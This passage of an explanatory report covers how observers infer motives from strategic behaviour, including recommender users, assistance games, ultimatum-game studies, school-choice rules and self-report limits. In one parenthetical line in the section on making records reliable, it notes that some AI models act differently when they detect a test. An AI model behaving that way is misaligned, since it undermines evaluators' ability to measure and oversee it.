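Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, a problem known as experimenter demand. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. First, each participant saw only one version of the incentive condition, which revealed nothing about how the algorithm worked, so the effect being tested would have been hard to guess. Second, some behaviour changed even though the instructions hadn't mentioned it, such as clicks on the controls. Third, people under 35 responded to the prospect of recommendations mainly by skipping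 songs, while older participants relied more on likes. A shared wish to please the researchers would not explain this difference.

This is fairly convincing for the incentive condition but less so for the information condition. Likes did fall among people whose instructions mentioned only listening time, but those people could easily have concluded that the researchers now cared less about likes. Also, if participants were planning ahead, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. They suggest that participants had brought habits from services like Spotify and relied on likes regardless of the instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people adapt to what they think an algorithm tracks than that they do so to get better songs later.

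Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they normally use or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classed 47 per cent as clearly strategic, 28 per cent as not strategic and 25 per cent as unclear. The 47 per cent figure is rough, because the proportions varied widely between sessions and the question was somewhat leading. But the answers are quite specific. Some people keep several accounts or use private browsing for anything they don't want to affect their recommendations. One person clicks "like" on videos they dislike, and leaves those videos playing in an empty room, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

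Users can also have other motives for acting strategically. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who choose whom to follow and what to share partly to change other people's feeds, because they believe the platform suppresses marginalised groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models users who rate items strategically to spread certain content, and finds that this leaves no user worse off in the model. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting.

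This makes success hard for a platform to measure. Cen and colleagues imagine a company that tries out a new algorithm and sees likes go up. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may like them less and be clicking more often to push the algorithm towards something else.

### Exaggerating in order to teach

Strategic behaviour can also help an observer. One of Cen and colleagues' participants hated a song by the band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing more punk. An observer who took the thumbs-up literally would be wrong to think the participant liked the song, but would correctly infer that they wanted more punk.

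Suppose a thermostat starts with an estimate that its owner likes 17 degrees and, after she adjusts it, averages that estimate with her setting. She likes 21. If she knows about the averaging, she sets it to 25, and the thermostat correctly settles on 21. But someone who reads only the log of her settings will think she likes 25. If she doesn't know about the averaging, she sets it to 21 and gets 19. We can infer what she wants from her setting only if we also know what she believes about the thermostat, just as Alice's call depended on what she believed about Bob's cards.

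AI researchers study teaching of this kind in assistance games. In the standard version, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out, a person and a robot share a utility function, but only the person knows it. The robot has to learn it, mainly from what she does. She has no reason to deceive the robot, yet she may still do better by acting differently from how she would act alone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* cites a 2016 result by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that merely watching a person do what is best for her is not, in general, the best way for a robot to learn.

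People may have reason to mislead a robot that serves several people with different tastes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* considers a robot that watches each person demonstrate a task and then acts for the group. If the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later, a theorem from voting theory applies. Unless the robot's rule involves chance, everyone has a best way to act regardless of what the others do only if the rule lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. In a small simulation, a program searched for one person's best demonstration, and whether it was honest depended on the other person's tastes. When their tastes overlapped, the best demonstration was the path she would have chosen anyway. When the other person cared only about something worthless to her, a misleading path served her better.

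### When a record becomes more reliable

Hiding the observation seems the simplest remedy, and Porat's results give it some support: participants gamed the prices more when they had been told about the pricing. But secrecy only works on people who don't suspect anything. Cen and colleagues' participants used likes freely even when nobody had told them that likes counted. (Some AI models likewise act differently when they detect a test.)

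Watching people in secret may also be less useful than it seems. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a shop that watches how often two friends chat online about a new video game. People with similar tastes enjoy talking to each other, so if the friends talk a lot and one buys the game, the shop can guess what the other would pay. Two friends who both badly want the game may therefore avoid discussing it. Only such buyers do this, and they can end up worse off as a result. The shop expects some pretence, so it sometimes ignores the data and charges everyone the same price, which reduces the reason to pretend. Its revenue is only slightly lower than if it had watched in secret, and Lin and colleagues advise sellers to be open about what they observe.

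Behaviour reveals more in one-off encounters. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, talented workers produced a lot 97 per cent of the time in the final stage, when nothing they did could count against them. Anonymity has the same effect if it prevents the observer from connecting one encounter with the next. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Liang's lecture note on Hart and Tirole's paper, shows that a seller who rents to buyers it cannot recognise earns as much as one who fixed its prices in advance, while a seller who recognises them earns less. But an observer who can't connect the encounters also can't learn about any one person over time.

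Competition changed behaviour even more. When each worker could choose between two firms, talented workers never held back in 180 opportunities, because a firm that raised the rent would usually lose them to the other. When workers had to compete for firms, the talented ones held back only 12 per cent of the time. Charness and colleagues suspect that these workers wanted firms to know they were talented, so that they would be hired again. If so, their high output was as strategic as the low output in the original game, although it correctly showed their ability.

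Recent work tries to learn from strategic agents without removing their reasons to be strategic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method by Liu and colleagues for a seller who sets prices from details that buyers report about themselves. Buyers distort those details to look less willing to pay. For a while, the seller charges random prices that ignore the details, so buyers gain nothing by distorting them, and the seller learns how the true details relate to what people will pay. The seller then returns to personal prices and corrects for the distortion it expects. Its total loss from not knowing demand at the start grows only with the square root of the number of sales, so a hundred times as many sales would mean about ten times the loss. But this guarantee holds only if the seller knows how much it costs buyers to distort their details.

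*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller facing some buyers who plan ahead and some naive buyers who don't. Over two rounds, adding a few naive buyers to a population of planners lowers the seller's revenue, even though the naive buyers choose honestly. A refusal becomes more believable because it could come from a naive buyer who places a low value on the good, so the planners refuse more often. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the result is better for the seller. Earlier models had predicted that a seller facing patient planners might learn nothing and, if some buyers valued the good at zero, give it away. The paper shows that this outcome no longer holds if even a small share of buyers are naive, and it describes other outcomes in which the seller learns a good deal.

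Inverse reinforcement learning has also begun to account for the observer's effect on behaviour. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) covers learners whose behaviour affects what the expert does. Earlier methods here assumed that the learner and expert wanted the same thing or exactly opposite things, but the new method allows their reward functions to differ in any way.

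Cost offers a different kind of protection, because people are less likely to fake something that is expensive to fake. At a first price of 7, the software buyer gives up 3 to gain 5.4. At 4.5, a refusal would cost 5.5, so the buyer stops pretending. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* applies the same idea to demonstrations, by writing a person's total payoff as

α × (value of the demonstration itself) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot does later).

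The larger α is, the more a misleading demonstration costs the person who gives it.

A sacrifice is good evidence of what an agent wants only if the agent gives up something it actually wants. If Alice wants Bob's company, she gives up nothing she cares about by winning chips early in the evening, so her hard play is weak evidence that she wants money, however large the pots. Leaving Bob's table to play against richer people across the room would be stronger evidence. She would go gladly if she wanted money, but if she wanted Bob's company, she would lose an hour of it by leaving and would probably stay unless she thought he would miss her.

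## Several motives at once

If Alice leaves Bob's table for a richer game, she probably wants money, but she needn't want only money. So far this report has given her one motive or the other, but most people in her position would want both and give each some weight. These weights are different from an observer's uncertainty about what she wants. Alice may know exactly that she gives money a weight of 0.6 and Bob a weight of 0.4, whereas an observer who thinks it 60 per cent likely that she wants only money may be wrong about her.

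Let w be the weight she gives to money and 1 − w the weight she gives to pleasing Bob. In the poker hand, every chip she wins costs her one unit of Bob's goodwill, so winning m chips is worth

w × m − (1 − w) × m = (2w − 1) × m.

A call is therefore worth (2w − 1)(150p − 50), where p is her estimate of her chance of winning. If Alice thinks she is ahead, with p at 0.98, she calls whenever w is above one half, so she acts the same with a weight of 0.51 as with a weight of 1. If she thinks she is behind, with p at 0.2, she calls whenever w is below one half. A call can therefore show at most whether w is above or below one half, and only to an observer who knows what she believes about her chance of winning.

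Counting how often she calls over many hands adds limited information about her motives. With mixed motives, the number in the earlier formula for how much a chip matters to her is k(2w − 1), where k measures how closely her choices follow her preferences. If she thinks she is ahead and calls 73 times in a hundred, k(2w − 1) is about 0.01. She may care only about money and choose rather erratically (w = 1, k = 0.01), or she may be fairly evenly torn and choose five times as consistently (w = 0.6, k = 0.05).

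### Putting a price on Bob's company

The hand can't reveal more about w because money and Bob always trade one for one. To narrow w down, the observer needs choices at other rates. Suppose Alice knows that a game across the room would bring her x chips in the next hour, but she would have to give up an hour with Bob. Suppose also that the hour with him is worth 200 units of goodwill. She stays with Bob if 200(1 − w) is more than wx, which means that

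w < 200 ÷ (200 + x).

If she stays when the other game is worth 50 chips, w is below 0.8. If she leaves when it is worth 300, w is above 0.4. An Alice who stays for 100 and leaves for 150 has a w between 0.57 and 0.67. (All of this assumes that she isn't leaving to make Bob miss her.)

These choices show directly that an hour with Bob is worth between 100 and 150 chips to her. The observer needs the figure of 200 to convert that range into a value of w, and this figure depends partly on how much she thinks Bob enjoys winning a chip from her. The range in chips is enough to predict whether she will stay next time.

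Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, calls a result like this partial identification. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he complains that social scientists have treated identification as yes-or-no, when data often confine a quantity to a range. Observing several choices at different prices can make that range narrow.

### Fairness or fear of rejection

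Economists meet the same problem in the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. They split it that way if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. A proposer who wanted only money, and expected responders to accept any positive amount, would offer the smallest amount possible. In experiments, many proposers offer about half.

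A proposer who offers half the money in an ultimatum game may want to be fair, or may be afraid of a refusal. Suppose the sum is 10 units and every responder accepts 5. Offering 5 leaves the proposer with a certain 5, while offering 2 leaves 8 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. A proposer who thinks an offer of 2 has a 0.5 probability of being accepted can expect 4 on average from it, and will offer 5 out of self-interest. One who thinks the probability is 0.9 can expect 7.2, and will offer 2 unless something other than money matters to them. The two offers have the same expected payoff when the probability is 0.625.

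Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple formula in 1999 for people who care about both money and equality:

value = own money − α × (amount by which the other player has more) − β × (amount by which the other player has less).

The numbers α and β are weights, like Alice's w. A proposer who keeps 8 and gives 2 is ahead by 6, so that outcome is worth 8 − 6β. If the proposer puts the chance of acceptance at 0.9, the low offer is worth 0.9(8 − 6β), and the even split is better only if β is above 0.41. If the proposer puts it at 0.5, the even split is better even when β is zero. A researcher who overestimates how confident proposers are that low offers will be accepted will therefore overestimate how much they care about fairness.

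The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the responder has to take whatever the proposer gives. Choosing an even split over keeping 8 then requires a β above 0.5, whatever the proposer believes about responders. (Adding further options to the game can change what dictators do.)

### Manski's argument

In *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002), Manski argued that researchers can't use choices in games of this kind to separate what players want from what they expect. A proposer picks the offer with the highest expected value, which is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the value of the outcome. The researcher sees only the chosen offer, so many combinations of motives and beliefs could explain it, as with Alice's call.

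Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming rational expectations, which here means that proposers know the true acceptance rates. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* points out that this is an odd assumption in an experiment meant to discover what kinds of people there are, because it supposes that the participants already know what the researcher is trying to learn. Without the assumption, the paper's method can't generally find the exact share of each kind of person, but it still puts informative limits on the shares.

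In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Manski recommended asking people what probabilities they have in mind. Economists had long avoided such subjective data, and he thought the assumptions they made about people's beliefs instead had little evidence behind them.

### The Dutch study

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, followed this advice with a much broader sample than the usual group of students. In March 2004, 1,263 members of a representative Dutch internet panel completed an experiment in which pairs divided 10 euros. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the ultimatum game or the dictator game, and to one of its two roles.

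Proposers could give 0, 1.50, 3, 4.50, 5.50, 7, 8.50 or 10 euros. Bellemare and colleagues left out the equal split so that everyone had to choose between slightly more and slightly less than half. Responders in the ultimatum game said in advance which of the eight offers they would accept. After making their offers, proposers in that game estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer.

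In the ultimatum game, 39 per cent of proposers offered 4.50 euros and 53 per cent offered 5.50. Among responders, 93 per cent would accept 4.50, but only 32 per cent would accept 3 and only 55 per cent would accept the whole 10 euros. Responders don't have to guess what the other player will do next, so refusals of the 10 euros suggest that many people dislike having more than someone else. But responders risked little money by refusing 10 euros, since hardly any proposers offered that much and responders could probably guess this.

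Bellemare and colleagues then estimated the motives with two models. One used the proposers' stated beliefs, corrected for the wording of the question. The other assumed that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. The *Supplement to “Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population”* (2008) gives the average weights for proposers and the second model's predictions for the dictator game.

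| | Model with stated beliefs | Model assuming correct beliefs | What dictators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of having less (α) | 0.30 | 0.64 | – |
| Dislike of having more (β) | 1.31 | 3.12 | – |
| Dictators who give nothing | 6.9% | 67.1% | 7.3% |
| Dictators who give 4.50 euros | 44.2% | 2.0% | 51.1% |

Both weights more than double when the model assumes correct beliefs. The offers of 5.50 euros help to explain why. At the true acceptance rates, offering 4.50 earns the proposer 5.13 euros on average and offering 5.50 earns 4.12. Anyone who knew those rates and still offered 5.50 gave up about a euro, which requires a β of at least 1.1. But proposers were much less sure that responders would accept a nearly equal split. For the study's baseline group, the estimated beliefs are about 54 per cent for an offer of 4.50 and 59 per cent for 5.50. The two offers then earn 2.99 and 2.65 euros,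 and a β of about 0.6 is enough to explain the more generous one. (These thresholds set α to zero, and a positive α would raise them.)

The dictator results are a good test because the weights in both models were estimated without them. The model with stated beliefs predicted roughly the right share of dictators who gave nothing, though it put too many at 5.50 euros and too few at 4.50. The model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that two-thirds would give nothing, but only 7 per cent did.

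The model that assumes correct beliefs has the larger β, yet it predicted more selfish dictators. This can happen because both models include an extra term that lets the dislike of being ahead grow faster or slower as the gap widens. In the correct-beliefs model, this dislike starts out strong but weakens sharply, so its proposers mind being slightly ahead more than they mind taking a bigger share. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows how assuming correct beliefs when people's beliefs are wrong can distort the estimated shape of a motive as well as its strength.

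### The same offer for different reasons

The stated beliefs also helped Bellemare and colleagues distinguish the motives of groups that behaved alike. They used their model to simulate four groups of men without jobs, who were young or old and had a lot of education or little. All four groups mostly made nearly equal offers in the ultimatum game. The young and highly educated men did so largely for strategic reasons, because they thought responders would probably refuse a lower offer. The older and less educated men cared more about equality.

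In the model from an earlier version of the study, *Actions and Beliefs* (2006), a young woman with a degree and no job has a 36 per cent chance of giving nothing as a dictator, but only a 2 per cent chance as a proposer in the ultimatum game. Her preferences are the same in both games, but as a proposer she thinks an offer of nothing has only a 12 per cent chance of being accepted.

Proposers' optimism about responders was also related to what they themselves wanted. The 2008 paper reports that optimists cared less about ending up with less than the other player. The 2006 version found that optimists disliked inequality more, and the published table of estimates gives a positive correlation of 0.92 where the text describes a negative one. The direction is therefore doubtful, but a correlation in either direction is a problem for any method that treats beliefs and motives as unrelated. For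 example, if optimists tend to be more selfish, some low offers that seem to result from optimism will really result from selfishness. Bellemare and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating beliefs and motives together and allowing them to be correlated.

The same problem affects the inference about Alice. The observer who concluded from her call that she was 90 per cent likely to want money assumed that 90 per cent of money-seekers and 90 per cent of Bob-seekers would think they were ahead. Suppose instead that the figures are 99 per cent for money-seekers and 81 per cent for Bob-seekers. The average is still 90 per cent, but her call now makes it only 84 per cent likely that she wants money. If the two figures are swapped, the probability rises to 99 per cent. People who want to lose might well be quicker to believe that they are losing, so the observer would need to know how beliefs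 differ between the two groups as well as the average.

Another approach is to assume less about beliefs and vary the game. Castillo, Cross and Freer, in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, had 83 people play ultimatum games in which the total sum and the cost of giving changed from round to round. They assumed that people like a change that benefits both players if they themselves gain at least as much as the other player, and that proposers expect responders to feel the same way. Under these and some standard assumptions, all of a proposer's offers should fit a single ranking.

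Of the 83 proposers, 69 were perfectly consistent and another nine very nearly so, which is good evidence that most had stable aims. But the ranking combines how much a proposer likes each division with how likely the responder is to accept it, so we can't tell from it whether an individual proposer was being fair or cautious.

### Motives that conflict over time

Someone who wants two things is consistent if they always trade them off at the same rate. Other people want one thing in the moment and another on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it.

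They apply this to people scrolling through posts or videos on a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. In their model, each user has an impulsive side, called system 1, and a forward-looking side, called system 2. After each item, there is a probability p that system 1 wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 benefits from the items for a while, and after each one there is a probability q that it is still interested. If an item is worth v on average during that time, and the user could get W by doing something else, then

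average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user is glad to be there. The second covers the time when system 1 keeps the user scrolling after system 2 would have stopped.

Suppose v is 4 and W is 1. If q is 0.8 and p is 0.5, an average session lasts six items and has a net benefit of 14. Swapping the two probabilities reduces the net benefit to 2 but changes neither the average session length nor its variation. The platform therefore could not tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited data on how long people stay.

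If the platform raises p to make the second feed more compulsive, sessions get longer, which looks like success. But the net benefit falls to zero when sessions average eight items, and if p rises any further, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

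Quitting reveals something about system 2 that scrolling doesn't, because system 2 controls the decision to visit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) extends the model but still has system 2 decide whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decide for how long. It also allows a person's intentions to differ between visits. Someone who wants news in the morning and distraction at night doesn't have conflicting motives, though a record that combines the two might make them seem to conflict.

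There is some evidence of such conflicts outside the model. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, in which the order in which people watched films differed from the preferences they had expressed by adding films to their queues. It also describes a study of Twitter, in which political posts chosen according to users' stated preferences left them more satisfied, and with fewer negative emotions, than posts chosen to increase engagement. The Twitter study is more informative about what people want because it looked at how users felt about what they got, whereas the difference found in the DVD study could also arise if people changed their minds.

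Neither study can settle which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the real ones, but acknowledge that one could say the person has two sets. Armstrong would keep even a momentary preference that the person would overrule on reflection, but with a very low weight, as he says in the comments on a later post in the *Figuring out what Alice wants* series. He would therefore give a little weight to the guest's wish for another crisp, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat only as an obstacle to what the guest wants.

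### When there is no settled weight to find

The price of an hour with Bob can help distinguish these cases. If Alice has stable mixed motives, she will turn down a game worth 100 chips and leave for one worth 150, whether she decides that afternoon or at the table. If her motives conflict, the price will change predictably. She may plan to leave for any game worth more than 50 chips, then turn down one worth 200 once Bob is sitting next to her. If she expects this, she might pay a friend to drag her away at ten o'clock. Someone with stable motives would have little reason to pay to lose an option, so this would be good evidence of a conflict.

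Alice may also be undecided. She might leave for 100 chips one evening and stay when offered 150 the next, with no pattern that depends on the time or on how close Bob is. The formula with k and w would still fit her choices, because indecision can produce the same record as random errors. It would give her a fixed w and a low k, as if she knew how much she wanted each thing but chose carelessly.

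If she hasn't yet settled how much weight to give each motive, more data on her past choices will describe her indecision more precisely but won't reveal those weights. Offering her a new choice to find out may itself push her towards whichever option she happens to pick.

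## Asking the agent

The observer could ask Alice what she wants instead of offering her new choices. But she might lie, she might not know, or the question might change what she wants. A remedy for one of these problems may not work for another. Paying Alice to be honest doesn't help if she is mistaken about what she wants, and asking her ten times makes matters worse if each question changes her preferences.

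### When an answer carries no information

Suppose another player asks Alice, within Bob's hearing, whether she is there for the money. She will say yes if it is true, but she will also say yes if she is there for Bob, because admitting that might put him off. An observer who thought the two motives equally likely before she answered should therefore still think so afterwards. Her answer in the second case is strategic misreporting, which means saying something false because of what listeners would do if they heard the truth.

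Armstrong points out that Alice could also be honest, or try a double bluff. Suppose 20 per cent of Bob-seekers admit what they want, and 10 per cent of money-seekers claim to want Bob to make the others misread how they play. If Alice says "money", the odds that she wants it are only 9 to 8. If she says "Bob", the odds that she wants him are 2 to 1, though that answer would be conclusive if no money-seekers bluffed.

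Her answer is more informative if the two kinds of Alice want the listener to do different things. Suppose a friend privately offers to find her a seat either in a richer game or next to Bob. A money-seeker values the game at 100 and the seat next to Bob at 20, and a Bob-seeker values them the other way round. Each does best by telling the truth, so the friend can believe either answer, even though neither takes Alice any money or effort to give.

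Now suppose the friend might gossip, and a Bob-seeker would lose 160 if Bob heard about her confession. If the chance of gossip is q, honesty is worth 100 − 160q to her and lying is worth 20, so she tells the truth only if q is below one half. The observer therefore needs to know who Alice thinks will hear her answer, as well as what she wants from them.

### Hiding the answer

Survey researchers can reduce the risk of gossip by making each answer ambiguous. In one version of a method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, people toss a coin in private. Those who get heads say "Bob" regardless of what they want, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 600 of 1,000 poker players say "Bob", about 500 of them will have tossed heads. The other 100 are among the 500 or so who tossed tails, so about 20 per cent of the players want Bob.

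This is useful for studying poker players in general but much less useful for learning about Alice. If she says "Bob", the probability that she wants him rises only from 20 to 33 per cent. If the coin were less likely to force an answer, the observer would learn more, but Alice would have less protection.

The method also relies on people following instructions that may embarrass them. If 100 of the 500 players who toss heads refuse to say "Bob", only 500 people will say it in total, and the researcher will conclude that nobody wants him.

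### Making the truth the best answer

Another approach is to let Alice's answer determine what she gets, under a rule that makes lying unprofitable. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published such a procedure in 1964. Alice states the smallest number of chips she would accept to give up an hour with Bob. A machine then draws a random offer, say between 0 and 300 chips. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she takes the chips and leaves. Otherwise she stays.

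Suppose the hour is really worth 120 chips to her. If she says 160 and the machine offers 140, she keeps the hour and misses a gain of 20. If she says 80 and the machine offers 100, she gives up the hour for 20 chips less than it is worth to her. Her figure affects whether she trades but not the price she gets, so she can't do better than to say 120.

But she can do almost as well by lying. If every offer is equally likely, misstating her price by d chips in either direction costs her d² ÷ 600 chips on average, so saying 80 instead of 120 costs less than 3 chips. If Alice would pay more than that to look less keen on Bob, she has a good reason to lie. The procedure also needs somebody who can deliver the hour or take it away, and the price doesn't show whether she wants Bob himself or a lift home.

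### How the Boston rule rewards a false list

The largest body of evidence on truth-inducing procedures comes from school admissions. Many cities ask families to rank schools and then assign places by a fixed rule. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof if nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever others submit.

The rule that Boston used until 2005 is not strategy-proof. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first. Until it is full, it admits them in order of priority, which may depend on where they live or whether they have a sibling there. In the second round, schools with places left consider the rejected students who ranked them second, and so on. Every admission is final.

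*Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) gives an example with four students. School A has two places, and schools B and C have one each. Students 1 and 2 like A best. Students 3 and 4 like B best and A second. Student 4 has the highest priority at A, and student 3 has the highest at B.

If everyone is truthful, B takes student 3 and rejects student 4. By the time A considers student 4, it has already given its places to students 1 and 2, so she ends up at C, her last choice. If she had falsely ranked A first, A would have admitted her.

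Deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof rule that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised, avoids this by making every admission provisional. Students apply to their first choice, and each school keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace students with lower priority. In the example, student 4 applies to B, is rejected, and then takes student 2's place at A, so trying her favourite first hasn't hurt her chance of getting into A.

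The best list under the Boston rule depends on what a family believes as well as what it wants. Suppose a family values its favourite school at 100, a safe school at 70 and the school it would otherwise end up with at 10. The safe school will admit the child if the family ranks it first but will be full after the first round. If p is the chance of getting into the favourite, ranking it first is worth

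100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p.

This is more than 70 only if p is above two-thirds. A family that puts its chances at one half should therefore list the safe school first, and so should a family that likes the safe school best. An observer who sees only the list can't tell the two families apart, just as with Alice's call.

Not everyone should misreport under the Boston rule. If the family's chances at its favourite school were 80 per cent, the truthful list would be better. *Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms* shows that, in a symmetric setting, truth-telling can be an equilibrium, meaning that no family would gain by being the only one to lie.

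Officials and newspapers have openly advised parents to rank schools strategically. *School choice* (Chen and Sönmez, 2006) quotes the Minneapolis placement centre's advice to list a true favourite first and two "realistic" schools after it. A newspaper in St Petersburg, Florida, advised parents to be realistic even about their first choice.

### How often people rank schools truthfully

Chen and Sönmez compared the Boston rule with two strategy-proof rules in a laboratory, where the experimenters knew which schools participants preferred because they set how much each place paid. In each session, 36 students at the University of Michigan competed for 36 places at seven imaginary schools. In the "designed" condition, many participants had the same favourites, as families often do, and earned 16 dollars for a place at their favourite school and 2 dollars for one at their least favourite. In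 the "random" condition, the payoffs followed no such pattern. Each figure below comes from 72 participants.

| Rule | Truthful, designed condition | Truthful, random condition |
|---|---|---|
| Boston rule | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72.2% | 55.6% |
| Top trading cycles (lets students trade their priorities) | 50.0% | 43.1% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the rules. Under the Boston rule, Chen and Sönmez usually counted a list as truthful only if the whole ranking was correct. Under the other two rules, they checked the list only down to the participant's local school, because everything below that was irrelevant. Even so, participants clearly responded to the Boston rule's incentives. They were less likely to be truthful when their favourite was one of the two smallest schools, where competition was greatest.

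Under the Boston rule, 70.8 per cent of participants got the school they had ranked first, but only 28.5 per cent got the one they liked best. School districts have cited figures like the first as evidence that parents are getting what they want. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, 75 per cent of new pupils got into their stated first choice.

Surprisingly, many people also lied when they had nothing to gain from it. Under deferred acceptance, 28 per cent of participants submitted false lists in one condition and 44 per cent in the other. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports that in later experiments, anywhere from 16 per cent to more than 90 per cent of participants were truthful under this rule.

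Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents, because parents rank schools in real life, and offered them 55 pounds for a place at their top school. Only 26 per cent ranked schools truthfully under deferred acceptance, although 88 per cent of participants passed the comprehension quiz. In a comparison group of university students, 22 per cent were truthful, and the students more often made the obvious mistake of not ranking their favourite school first when they were certain to get in.

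*School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,022 people. About 92 per cent of false lists left the participant's own school unchanged under deferred acceptance, whereas almost two-thirds of false lists changed it under the Boston rule.

Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent can't gain by lying about her preferences, but she won't necessarily lose by it either. For example, a student who leaves a school off her list is no worse off if that school would have rejected her anyway. Such lies may hardly matter to the school system, but they matter to an observer trying to learn what she wants, because a false list misrepresents her preferences just as much when it changes nothing as when it loses her a place.

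Cerrone and colleagues also found that people were more honest under the Boston rule when they had a right of appeal, as parents in England do. When participants could appeal against rejection by a school they had ranked above the one they got, the share of truthful lists rose from 28 to about 39 per cent. The right of appeal made it less risky to rank an ambitious school first, and participants who left that school out gave up the chance to appeal.

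### False rankings where careers are at stake

Perhaps people would take more care over a more important decision. Graduate psychology programmes in Israel have used a version of deferred acceptance since 2014, and some offer both funded and unfunded places, which applicants rank separately. The funding is prestigious and comes with no obligations, so it is hard to see why anyone would prefer an unfunded place.

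The organisers had told applicants in several ways that honesty was the best policy. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer nevertheless found, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, that some applicants ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same programme, or left the funded one out. Of the 704 applicants whose lists could reveal this mistake, 137 (19.5 per cent) made it. The true rate of misreporting is probably higher, since nobody can tell from a list whether an applicant has put the wrong programme first.

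American medical students are another well-informed group, because a version of deferred acceptance assigns them to their first jobs as doctors. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 of them shortly after they had submitted their real lists. Under the same rule, the students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, each with a gift card of a different value. Every student had some chance at every programme, so a false list lowered their expected payment. Even so, 23 per cent submitted one.

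Many of these people probably misunderstood the rule. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey at one medical school in which 63 per cent of students said their ranking would be at least moderately influenced by how competitive they thought they were, which should have no influence. Hassidim and colleagues found that weaker applicants were more likely to misreport. This fits the explanation, because they have more reason to think that aiming high wastes a choice.

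But some of the false lists may reflect a real preference. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that people may dislike being turned down by their first choice, or enjoy looking forward to a place they ranked highly. Such a person wants both a good programme and no disappointment, so a rule that is strategy-proof for someone who cares only about the programme isn't strategy-proof for her.

Asking people afterwards whether they were honest doesn't solve the problem. Hassidim and colleagues compared applicants' answers to a survey with their actual lists and found that the survey understated how often they had misreported.

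Che and colleagues describe a way to infer preferences without trusting the lists students submit. Suppose four schools admit students by exam score, with minimum scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A student with a score of 0.7 could have attended any of the first three. If she ends up at the second, the analyst concludes that she prefers it to the first and third, but concludes nothing about the fourth. This works even if her list was false, provided it didn't keep her out of a school she wanted more.

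They also report simulations by Georgy Artemov and colleagues of what would happen if the admission rules changed. Analysts who assumed that students would keep submitting the same lists made wrong predictions 40 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for those who inferred preferences from the places students got. In this case, at least, the places students got, considered alongside the others they could have had, were a better guide to what they wanted than what they said.

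### When the agent doesn't know

Alice may be willing to tell the truth and still give a wrong answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On their account, people explain their actions by looking for a plausible cause and reporting it. These explanations are often right, but only because the plausible cause is often the real one.

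In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

People can also be wrong about whether their feelings have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray in which people afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to a fake, calm heartbeat that they believed was their own. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a control group did, but they didn't say they were any less afraid.

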